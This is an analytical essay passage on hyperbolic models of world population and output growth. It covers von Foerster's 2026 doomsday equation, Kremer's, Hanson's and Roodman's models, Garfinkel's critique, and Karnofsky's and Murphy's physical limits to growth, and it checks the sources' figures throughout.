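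Gordon is right that running water could only arrive once, but the same is true of the wheel and writing. His argument also requires that no equally important inventions remain, which history can't establish. Someone in 1870 who listed every invention they could foresee would have missed most of what came next. Gordon's view still makes the modern era exceptional, but it puts the peak before 1970.

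### How output can accelerate anyway

Growth in total output can speed up even while research productivity falls. Roodman starts from the usual assumption that doubling labour and capital doubles output if technology stays the same. If technology improves too, output more than doubles, and the extra output can support more people, capital and research.

For example, suppose that in a simplified farming economy, a fixed supply of land accounts for a third of output, and people have children until income per person falls back to subsistence. If technology doubles, the population can grow eightfold. With β at 2 and λ at 1, each researcher then contributes a quarter as much growth as before, but there are eight times as many researchers, so technology and output both grow twice as fast.

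With β at 3.4, growth in the same economy would slow by about a quarter. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't determine whether growth speeds up or slows down, and Roodman claims only that output accelerates for values that look plausible. The mechanism also requires higher output to lead to a larger population. Davidson says this link ended in the leading economies in about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Growth could accelerate in this way again if output could buy more research labor directly, as it might if machines learned to do researchers' work.

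## Von Foerster's population equation and its 2026 date

One forecast based on the feedback between people and inventions has an exact date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population stayed above the curve for more than thirty years, then fell far below it. Few other forecasts of accelerating growth have reached their predicted dates.

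### How the authors built the curve

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students. The three started from a simple model in which a population's growth rate is births per person minus deaths per person. If that rate never changes, growth is exponential. In most species the rate falls as the population gets denser, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The population then levels off, as biologists had seen with fruit flies in milk bottles.

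The authors thought people might be different because they can communicate. People who communicate can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. Each additional person might then make the others safer and better fed, so the growth rate would rise with numbers:

growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

Here N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants. This is the hyperbolic equation s·y^B again, with B equal to 1/k. Its solution is

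N = K / τ^k

where τ (tau) is the number of years left until the date of infinity and K is another constant.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another. The curve with the smallest squared errors had these values:

- Date of infinity: 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years
- K: 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
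- k: 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Because k is so close to 1, population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own formula gives 0.503.)

Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They added that their own forecast extended the evidence by only 4%. The 4% figure is correct in calendar years but misleading for this kind of curve. On the curve, population doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, then more than three more times by 2020. Measured in doublings, the forecast for 2020 extended the evidence by about two thirds.

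### A joke date and a serious argument

The predicted date has an error of 5.5 years either way, a range that runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032, so the exact day was not a statistical result. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and his co-authors also did not expect an infinite number of people. Their subtitle made the result conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and Time (1960) reported that von Foerster was using the equation to get attention for a real problem.

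Von Foerster and his coauthors seem to have meant their policy conclusion more seriously. They argued that people could control their own numbers rather than wait for famine to do it. They imagined a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and still could not fully separate the joke from the warning. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern writes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and that an early draft had humanity "choke" to death before he settled on the funnier "squeezed". Von Foerster also wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science* before learning that the letter was a joke.

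Other letters were seriously hostile. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The replies defended the mathematics under all three authors' names, though MacEachern found that von Foerster wrote them alone. In 1962 the authors published a follow-up, which Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is a calculation of what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Critics who called the infinity absurd were therefore attacking something the authors hadn't predicted. But the authors had invited the confusion by writing that they could "predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

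### Ahead of the curve, then far below it

The year 1990 is 36.87 years before the formula's 2026 date. Raising 36.87 to the power 0.99 gives 35.6, and dividing 179 billion by 35.6 gives a population of 5.0 billion. The table compares such results with the United Nations' current estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
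| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | more than three times too high |

For a while, the formula consistently beat conventional population projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). The mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975, "Is Doomsday on Target?" Stuart Umpleby titled his 1987 note "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

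Comparing totals was a poor test, however, because a total responds slowly to a change in growth. The growth rate shows sooner whether a hyperbolic trend is continuing. In the 1970s, population grew 1.9% a year, almost exactly the rate the formula required. In the 1980s it grew 1.8% a year, when the formula required 2.4%, and in the 1990s it grew 1.5%, when the formula required 3.2%. So when Umpleby published his note, population was ahead of schedule, but its lead was shrinking and growth had stopped accelerating.

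The formula required the population to grow by 14% a year by 2020. To achieve that, every woman between 15 and 49 would have had to give birth about every twenty months. The population would have fallen below the curve even if family sizes had not shrunk, because the curve's growth rate passes 4% a year in about 2002, and hardly any country has ever grown that fast through births alone.

### Why population growth slowed

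The population growth rate peaked within a few years of the paper. Older estimates, still widely quoted, put the peak at about 2.1% a year in 1968. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) gives a newer figure of about 2.3% in 1963, which partly reflects China's recovery from famine. On either estimate, the rate has since fallen by more than half, to about 0.9%.

In what demographers call the demographic transition, death rates usually fall first, as medicine, hygiene and food supplies improve. Birth rates stay high for a generation or more, so population grows quickly. Then parents have fewer children, and growth slows. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) notes that the population boom happened because more children survived, and that families shrank as contraception spread and people moved to cities. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1960s and now have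 just over two.

Von Foerster and his colleagues treated the acceleration in population growth as a lasting effect of human cooperation, but much of the recent part came from falling death rates, which can speed up growth only until most children survive. Cooperation may well have produced the medicine and food that lowered death rates, but it didn't guarantee that people would keep turning better conditions into larger families.

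The evidence was hard to see in 1960. Richer families in the leading economies had been having fewer children since about 1880, but most of the world's people lived in other countries, where death rates were still falling. The United States was also in the middle of its baby boom, which made the fall in births look reversible. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

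Rising income doesn't fully explain the fall in birth rates, which also dropped steeply in some countries that were still poor, such as Bangladesh. But the argument holds as long as richer populations no longer grow faster. The world birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level, roughly the cut von Foerster wanted, and in most countries the decline happened without compulsion.

### A hyperbola of three centuries

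Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of N, because on such a chart a hyperbola with k equal to 1 is a straight line that falls to zero at the date of infinity. He found that one hyperbola doesn't describe the whole record:

- Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling about every 1,900 years.
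- From then until about 1700, it accelerated slowly, on a curve that would have reached infinity only in 3130.
- From about 1700 to 2000, population followed a much steeper hyperbola heading for 2030.
- Since 2000 it has fallen clearly below that hyperbola.

If Yakovenko is right, the 1960 fit was less impressive than it looked. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, half as many as his early curve gives. A fit to modern estimates of population before Elizabeth I's reign would have put the date of infinite population about eleven centuries after 2026, not within 110 years of it. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) likewise finds that the 1960 curve describes the industrial era well, up to a reversal that began about six decades ago.

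Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. This is weak evidence about causes, since a larger population burns more fuel whatever made it grow.

His own forecast already looks too low. To keep 1/N from reaching zero, he replaced the straight line with a curve that bends and rises again, so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. Popular Science put world population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026. He used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but his formula also implies growth below 0.4% in 2026, less than half the actual rate. The early decline results from his choice of a symmetric curve, in which population falls as fast as it rose, and nothing he says about birth rates requires it.

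Other forecasters expect a much later peak. The United Nations projects 10.3 billion people in 2084, while Bradshaw (2026) extends a different curve and gets 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. Researchers who agree that hyperbolic growth has ended still differ by about four billion people in their forecasts.

### The broken link from wealth to people

Birchenall thinks von Foerster and his coauthors did sound mathematics but mistook the conditions of their own time for permanent ones. He notes that the same method would have failed earlier. Somebody in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The 1960 forecast failed despite fitting two millennia of data because the fit described past population without showing that the cause of its growth would last.

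In his essay *1960*, Scott Alexander argues that for most of history, population and output accelerated together through a loop where more output fed more people, who made more inventions. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world output followed an even steeper curve than population until 1973. In Alexander's account, the loop broke when people stopped having more children as they got richer. Extra output went into machines instead, and in his example a tractor can do a farm worker's job but can't invent anything.

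The idea production function supports this reasoning. When ideas get harder to find, technology can keep accelerating only if research effort grows faster and faster. A rising share of people doing research can't replace population growth forever.

Alexander's historical chart is less convincing. It plots how long each doubling of world output took against the number of years before 2020, and he concludes that an Egyptian or Roman economist could have predicted infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. A reader objected that the choice of 2020 affects the result. With 2050 or 2100 instead, the recent points fall much closer to the earlier trend line, and the slowdown around 1960 is less obvious. Alexander replied with a chart by Christiano that plots doubling times against the size of the economy and uses no dates. It shows the same slowdown, so the slowdown doesn't depend on the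 choice of year, although the claim about the Egyptian economist still does.

Alexander and Yakovenko also disagree about the Industrial Revolution. Alexander, following Christiano, suspects that it didn't change the trend in total output. On this view, technology had begun to improve faster than people could reproduce, so for the first time incomes rose as well as population. Yakovenko sees a sudden change in the pace of population growth around 1700. Population is a different measure from output, and the estimates before 1700 are too rough to show whether the change was smooth or sharp.

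The disagreement affects what to expect after the break. If a single feedback loop drove growth for thousands of years, restoring the loop should restore acceleration. If growth changed pace when people found a new source of energy, the next change may need something equally new, and the old curve cannot be used to date it. Alexander favours the first view and suggests that AI could restore the missing link in the loop, because money could then buy researchers directly. He expects another bottleneck to stop such growth eventually, much as the limits of human reproduction would have stopped von Foerster's curve.

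## Ten thousand years of world output: Hanson's and Roodman's models

The failure of the 1960 population forecast doesn't settle whether output will keep accelerating, because output can accelerate even after population stops doing so. Robin Hanson and David Roodman each fitted a model to many thousands of years of world output. In Hanson's model, growth is steady apart from a few jumps to faster rates, while in Roodman's, a single process speeds up growth as the economy gets larger. Extended forward, both models predict far faster growth within this century. But since 2019 world output has grown less than half as fast as Roodman's curve implies, and the ancient data are too rough to show which model describes the past better.

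### Estimating ancient output

For most of history, world output is an estimate of population multiplied by a guess at average income. Roodman takes his early population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Such figures draw on old censuses and on how many people a given type of farming can feed. McEvedy and Jones jokingly admitted that they had pulled some of their numbers out of the sky.

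Roodman takes the $400 subsistence income for 10,000 BCE from Maddison, whose estimates start at $467 for the year 1, followed by $453 for the year 1000. Between dates with income figures, Roodman assumes income per person rises and falls with population. For 5000 BCE, with a population of 5 million, this gives $404 per person, or a world output of about $2 billion.

Under that assumption, estimated income can move in the wrong direction. Historians think the Black Death raised average income in Europe, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because population fell. DeLong, whose series Hanson used, inferred ancient incomes from how income and population growth moved together after 1800. He estimated that income rose by about a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison estimated that it fell slightly.

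Published population totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's figures. A database made for climate research gives wider margins of error: 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Roodman uses these margins to give the oldest figures about a third as much weight as the newest.

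### Kremer's model of people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the long acceleration and a way to test it. He assumed that every person has the same chance of inventing something everyone can use, and that population grows until income falls back to subsistence.

If land accounts for a third of output, as in the earlier farming example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. The two assumptions then give

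growth rate of technology = g·L

growth rate of population = 3g·L

where L is population and g is a constant. Suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year. Their number grows 0.06% a year, and when it reaches 200 million, both rates have doubled. The growth rate is proportional to population, so the exponent B equals 1. If ideas get harder to find, B is lower. With β at 2, for example, it is a third.

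Kremer fitted the model to population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22 when he used data only up to 1960, just before population growth began to slow. The standard error (the typical error of such an estimate) was 0.11. Roodman's own estimate for population, using a different method and later data, is about 0.56.

Population and its growth rate could have risen together for other reasons, so Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby from the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reached the others.

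The broad pattern fits the prediction. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The Old World also had the most advanced technology, while Tasmanians lacked even some of the tools that Australians used. The people of Flinders Island had died out a few thousand years after losing contact with their neighbours.

However, the comparison covers only five places, and they differed in more than size. Much of Australia is desert, and Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. Estimates for Tasmania run from 0.02 to 0.07 people per square kilometre, so it may have been more densely populated than Australia despite being far smaller. The comparison makes it more plausible that large populations help technology advance, but it can't give a reliable value of B. Roodman considered fitting his own model to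 separate regions but decided against it, partly because his source has population estimates for the Americas at only seven dates before European contact affected them.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised until December 2000) treats economic history as a series of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly steady exponential growth. In the simplest version of the model, world output is a sum of exponential terms. A fast-growing term starts out too small to notice and eventually becomes larger than all the others.

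He preferred a version in which the modes affect each other. It combines an old sector x and a new sector y as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, as when farmers take land from foragers, while a smaller a makes it more gradual, as when factories supply farmers with better tools. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry.

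| Mode | Doubling time, preferred version | Doubling time, plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed term between farming and industry | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

The plain sum needs the unnamed term because the Industrial Revolution was too gradual to fit an abrupt switch. In the preferred version, the industrial doubling time is much shorter than any the world has experienced, because Hanson thought the economy was only about halfway through the transition.

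To project how fast the next mode would grow, he assumed that its speedup over industry would be similar to the earlier speedups between modes. Farming grew about 250 times faster than foraging, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. He also compared foraging with the growth of animal brains before humans appeared. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, roughly 150 times more slowly than the foraging economy. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

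The result depends more on the choice of model than that narrow range suggests. The plain sum gives anything from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to four years. Hanson (1998), announcing the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, expected a doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000, he described it as "measured in days, not years", but called the evidence for this weak.

The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson first assumed that each mode would enlarge the world economy by a similar factor before the next took over. Foraging had enlarged it about 480-fold and farming about 190-fold. Industry had already exceeded both, so this assumption put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, before he finished the paper. When he used the growth of animal brains instead, he got 2072. When he counted only each mode's own growth while it was the largest, the dates moved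 to 2067, 2075 and 2120.

All this rests on two transitions in the economic record, since the third compares brain size with output. The foraging rate also depends on very few data. Hanson used two population figures from before 10,000 BCE: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman found an apparent error in the source of the second figure. The source's population density and land area multiply to nearly 10 million people, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE. If the larger number were right, the foraging population would have shrunk between 750,000 and 10,000 BCE.

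Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth in the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the 37-fold rise in his data. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mostly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. He concluded that estimates of a mode's speed are more reliable than estimates of its date.

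Later data count against Hanson's estimate of speed. The preferred version puts the midpoint of the transition in 2020, when growth should be halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at about 5.7% a year and still rising. World output has grown about 3% a year since 2019. If the industrial economy's true doubling time is about 20 years, the same three ratios (with the last one recalculated) give a doubling time for the next mode of between four weeks and five months. A new mode could still be extremely fast, but changing this one number changes the estimate about tenfold.

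### Roodman's single accelerating process

Roodman started from the hyperbolic equation and added a constant rate of loss or gain, δ (delta), and random shocks:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Roodman's full equation also makes the size of the shocks depend on the size of the economy. Shocks have lasting effects because a society that invents the wheel a thousand years early has a larger economy from then on and so grows faster. Ordinary curve-fitting instead treats each error as independent of the last. In his simulated histories, all starting in 10,000 BCE, one economy reached infinite output by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE.

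Roodman hoped that adding chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, the fitted model gives odds of about 1 in 10^69 that an economy as large as that of 2019 never gets there. Such odds apply only if the equation is exactly right, and his own tests show that it isn't. The results also vary with the choice of data:

| Data used | B (standard error) | Median year of infinite output |
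|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |

He mildly prefers the first row. Yearly figures include short-lived booms and slumps, which can hide a slow tendency for growth to rise. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the most speculative figures and the period before people had language. On the smooth curve, growth would pass 30% a year around 2040, about seven years before output became infinite.

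The long series has another problem. When Roodman fitted the model to yearly data and started it in 1 million BCE, the model implied a 98% chance that the economy would never take off. He offers two explanations. Humanity may have been lucky, and only in lucky histories would anyone be around to write about it. Or the model may lack something important, as he thinks it surely does. For example, it omits the way larger populations kept pushing income back down towards subsistence for most of history.

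The date changes by only a few years if the figures are all too high or all too low. When Roodman raised every figure by its margin of error, the median year moved to 2043, and when he lowered them all, it moved to 2050. These tests don't show what would happen if some ancient figures were too high and others too low. Mixed errors like these could turn a jump into a smooth curve or the reverse.

New data have moved the date much more. Using figures only up to 2000, Roodman's method puts the median date for infinite output at 2031. Nineteen more years of data moved it sixteen years later, to 2047, so the projected wait shortened by only three years. DeLong's figures up to 2000 give 2022, but output did not explode that year.

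Other hyperbolic fits give different dates for infinite output. One that Hanson tried for comparison gave 2004. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, got 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows that the date depends on the period used. Growth between the years 0 and 500 implies infinite output sometime from 1700 to 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies the late twentieth century. Roodman's standard error of eight years for his preferred date therefore greatly understates the real uncertainty.

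### Where the model fits badly

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date, simulating many paths to the next date, and checking where actual output fell among them. For 1820, he used data up to 1700, and the actual output of $741 billion was at the 95th percentile of the simulated results.

The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those dates included the earlier burst of growth. If the model were right, each result would have a one in ten chance of being that high, and three given results in a row would have a one in a thousand chance. The 14 results contain 12 possible runs of three, but the chance that at least one run would be all that high is still only about 1%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

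World output since 1960 has been lower than the model predicted. The model's errors come in long runs, so it fails a standard test of independence. It describes the broad rise in growth since 10,000 BCE quite well, but it misses both the speed of industrialisation and the slowdown after it.

### The curve since 2019

Roodman's article also extends a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047. World output on this curve is $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. The first figure is for ten years before the end and the second for one year before, so output rises about 61-fold as the time left shrinks to a tenth. That is enough to work backwards:

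output = $500 trillion × (10 / years left)^1.79

In 2019, with 28 years left, the formula gives $79 trillion, slightly above the $73.6 trillion in Roodman's data. In 2025, with 22 years left, it gives $122 trillion. Output on the curve therefore grows by 54% in six years, or about 7.5% a year.

Actual output grew about 19% over those six years, or 3% a year, according to the IMF's growth rates. The pandemic explains only a small part of the gap, since growth from 2022 to 2025 averaged only about 3.5%. The world economy would have to grow almost 16% a year from its actual 2025 level to reach $500 trillion in 2037.

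The curve's timing was wrong, though six years can't rule out a later acceleration. Still, the shortfall began long before 2019, so it is hard to blame on bad luck. On a hyperbola with B at 0.55, an economy growing 3% a year would reach infinite output in about 60 years. If growth stays at 3%, that date will move back a year every year.

### Steady acceleration or separate jumps

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in 2020 that the data from before modern times are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a few separate jumps. He found it plausible that growth worked differently in each era. Foragers who move around can't accumulate much capital. Farmers can clear land and breed better animals, but they depend on muscle, wood and wind for power. Industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research.

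Modern countries give this view some support, since their growth sometimes surges after they remove an obstacle such as bad government, without any large change in population. Perhaps the whole world once had such obstacles. Garfinkel also fitted a curve to population up to 1700 and found that B could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, but he gave the result little weight because the data were so bad.

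Average growth rates calculated from Roodman's own series show the difficulty:

| Period | Growth of world output, % a year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 |

Supporters of steady acceleration can point to the overall rise and treat the first millennium as a setback, while supporters of separate jumps can point out that growth stayed near 0.1% for about six thousand years after 5000 BCE. The apparent slowdown in the first millennium could also be due to one wrong figure. If output in the year 1 was half the estimate, which is within the margin of error, growth rose from 0.06% in the millennium before to 0.11% in the millennium after.

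Growth clearly sped up at some point before industry. Output rose about fivefold from the year 1 to 1700. If it had grown at that pace for the previous 10,000 years, it would have risen about 14,000-fold, and the world economy of 10,000 BCE would have supported only 14,000 people. The usual estimate is 4 million, a gap too large for any plausible error to explain. But a single jump when farming spread would explain the change as well as steady acceleration would.

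Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals one, as in Kremer's model. He thought the important question was whether B exceeds zero, since any positive B makes growth accelerate. He also argued that a claim about fit needs an explicit account of the errors. Without one, a curve of any shape can be said to fit, because any gap between the curve and the data can be attributed to error.

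Roodman is right about the mathematics, and evidence against B = 1 is no evidence against 0.55. But his reply doesn't answer the complaint about the data, because Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 excluded one but also included zero. Roodman's statistical test strongly rejects exponential growth, but it compares his model with one constant growth rate for the whole period, which Hanson and Garfinkel also reject. A useful test would compare steady acceleration with two or three jumps, but the ancient figures are probably too poor to support one. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

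### What each reading implies for this century

Roodman treats his result as a sign that growth may accelerate again, most plausibly through AI, and that the human economy is less stable than it has seemed in recent history. Part of his case rests on changing the standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. Solow's model produces steady growth because it assumes technology improves at a constant rate. Roodman instead assumes people can invest output in technology, as they do in machines.

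In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. If a generation doubles all four, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, capital and skill, and better technology makes each unit twice as productive. Investing four times as much as before then triples all four, and output rises ninefold. Roodman therefore finds the steady growth of the richest countries harder to explain than acceleration. Davidson attributes that steadiness to the fall in birth rates.

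Instability could also lead to collapse. In another of Roodman's simulations, the economy uses up natural resources faster than they recover. Output shoots up, resources run out and output falls almost to zero. The simulation is a poor forecast because people in it never change their behaviour as resources run down, but it shows that a model with accelerating growth need not end in infinite output.

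If Hanson's account is right, steady growth today is weak evidence about whether a new mode is coming, because annual output figures would give almost no warning. He illustrated this with a mode in which output doubles every 2.3 weeks and which first becomes noticeable in 2041. It raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous level in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, for example from 3% to 3.18%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

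Roodman points out that Hanson's growth modes, if they continued, would also lead towards infinity. If each mode is about 150 times faster than the last and lasts for eight doublings, a mode in which output doubles every two weeks lasts sixteen weeks, and the next lasts less than a day. Physical limits would end such a series very quickly.

Garfinkel's reading gives no date or speed. In the report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson describes an "ignorance perspective" for people who trust none of these models. Growth has increased greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so he thinks 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another increase.

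The implied chance of another increase this century depends on whether one measures time in years or in doublings of output. Two increases in 12,000 years, from farming and industry, give a chance of about 1% for another by 2100. But world output has doubled only about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, and at 3% growth it will double about three more times by 2100. Two increases in 15 doublings give a chance of about one in three. Counting by doublings makes sense if people in a larger economy are more likely to discover a new way to grow, as Kremer and Hanson both suggest, but two events are too few to show whether they are.

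## Karnofsky's argument that present growth cannot last

Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that if the world economy keeps growing 2% a year, in 8,200 years every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth therefore has to slow at some point. But on this calculation the slowdown could come at almost any time in those 8,200 years, so Karnofsky needs separate claims about AI to conclude that something extraordinary may happen this century.

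### One world economy per atom

An economy that grows 2% a year becomes ten times larger every 116 years. There are about 70.5 such periods in 8,200 years, so output would grow by a factor of 3 × 10^70.

To count the atoms, Karnofsky takes a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 × 10^12 times that of the Sun, and divides it by the mass of a hydrogen atom:

(4.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^30 kg) / (1.67 × 10^−27 kg) ≈ 5.4 × 10^69

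He rounds this up to 10^70. The true number is lower, because hydrogen is the lightest atom and most of the galaxy's mass is probably dark matter, which isn't made of atoms. Nothing travels faster than light, so people couldn't leave the galaxy in 8,200 years, or even reach most of it.

These details hardly matter, because a tenfold error in the number of atoms moves the date by only 116 years. The growth rate matters more. At 3% a year, the economy would reach the same size in about 5,500 years, and at 1% in about 16,300.

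Karnofsky adapted the argument from Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009). Hanson assumed that output doubles every 15 years, which would multiply it by 10^200 in 10,000 years, according to a passage quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support 10^130 of today's economies.

The same method works for any limit on the size of the economy:

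| Assumed limit | Growth from today's size | Years of 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| A million times today's output | 10^6 | 700 |
| The galaxy yields as much per atom as the Earth does now | 10^20 | 2,300 |
| One of today's world economies per human body's worth of atoms | 10^42 | 4,900 |
| One per atom | 10^70 | 8,100 |
| One per bit of information the galaxy could hold in theory | 4 × 10^106 | 12,400 |

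The last row comes from a reader's comment on Karnofsky's essay, and the first is only an illustration.

The fourth row leads to Karnofsky's claim that this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be. If output never shrinks, the economy can grow at 2% or more for no more than about 82 future centuries before it reaches the limit. The twentieth century is the only past century in which it grew this fast.

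The number 80 is a maximum that depends on a very generous limit to growth. If output can grow only a millionfold, at most seven more centuries can match today's rate. Karnofsky notes that no such maximum applies to a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers, since each recovery could add more centuries of fast growth.

### The energy version

The physicist Tom Murphy found a nearer limit in energy use. In Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), he calculates that US energy use has grown 2.9% a year since 1650. He extrapolates at 2.3%, which multiplies energy use by about ten every century. The Sun gives off roughly 3 × 10^13 times as much power as people were using, or 13.5 factors of ten, so people would need all of it in 1,350 years. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, which adds 11 factors of ten and 1,100 years, so people would be using all the energy of the galaxy's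 stars in about 2,500 years.

Murphy adds in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* that continued growth in energy use would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of energy, because the energy people use ends up as heat. Moving industry into space would avoid this, but the energy output of the stars would still limit growth.

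Output can grow while energy use doesn't, which weakens the energy version of the argument. Murphy later discussed on Do the Math a reader's point that US energy use had stopped growing exponentially in recent decades. The United States now uses about as much energy as it did in 2000, though its output is more than 60% higher. Murphy thinks growth without more energy has limits too. If energy use stayed level while output grew 2% a year for 1,000 years, each unit of energy would have to support 400 million times as much output as it does now. That sounds implausible, but it is physically possible unless there is a limit to how much value people can get from a unit of energy.

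### Can value grow without matter?

In Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson's argument: "Economics is about value, not matter." If people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, he argued, everyone could rule a simulated paradise and growth could continue without more atoms. He expected Hanson to answer that detailed simulations need too much computing power, but he doubted that anyone would care about microscopic detail. Hanson doubted that virtual experiences could raise living standards by such enormous factors.

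Many of Karnofsky's readers made the same objection as Caplan. Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021) accepts that value need not be proportional to matter. If people valued a single experience at 10^71 times today's annual world output, one person having it would make the economy that large. To show how good the experience would have to be, Karnofsky argues that somebody who valued it that highly, and didn't mind risk, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took this gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that all of them died.

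Karnofsky also considers a more generous scenario, in which the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, and every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better than that.

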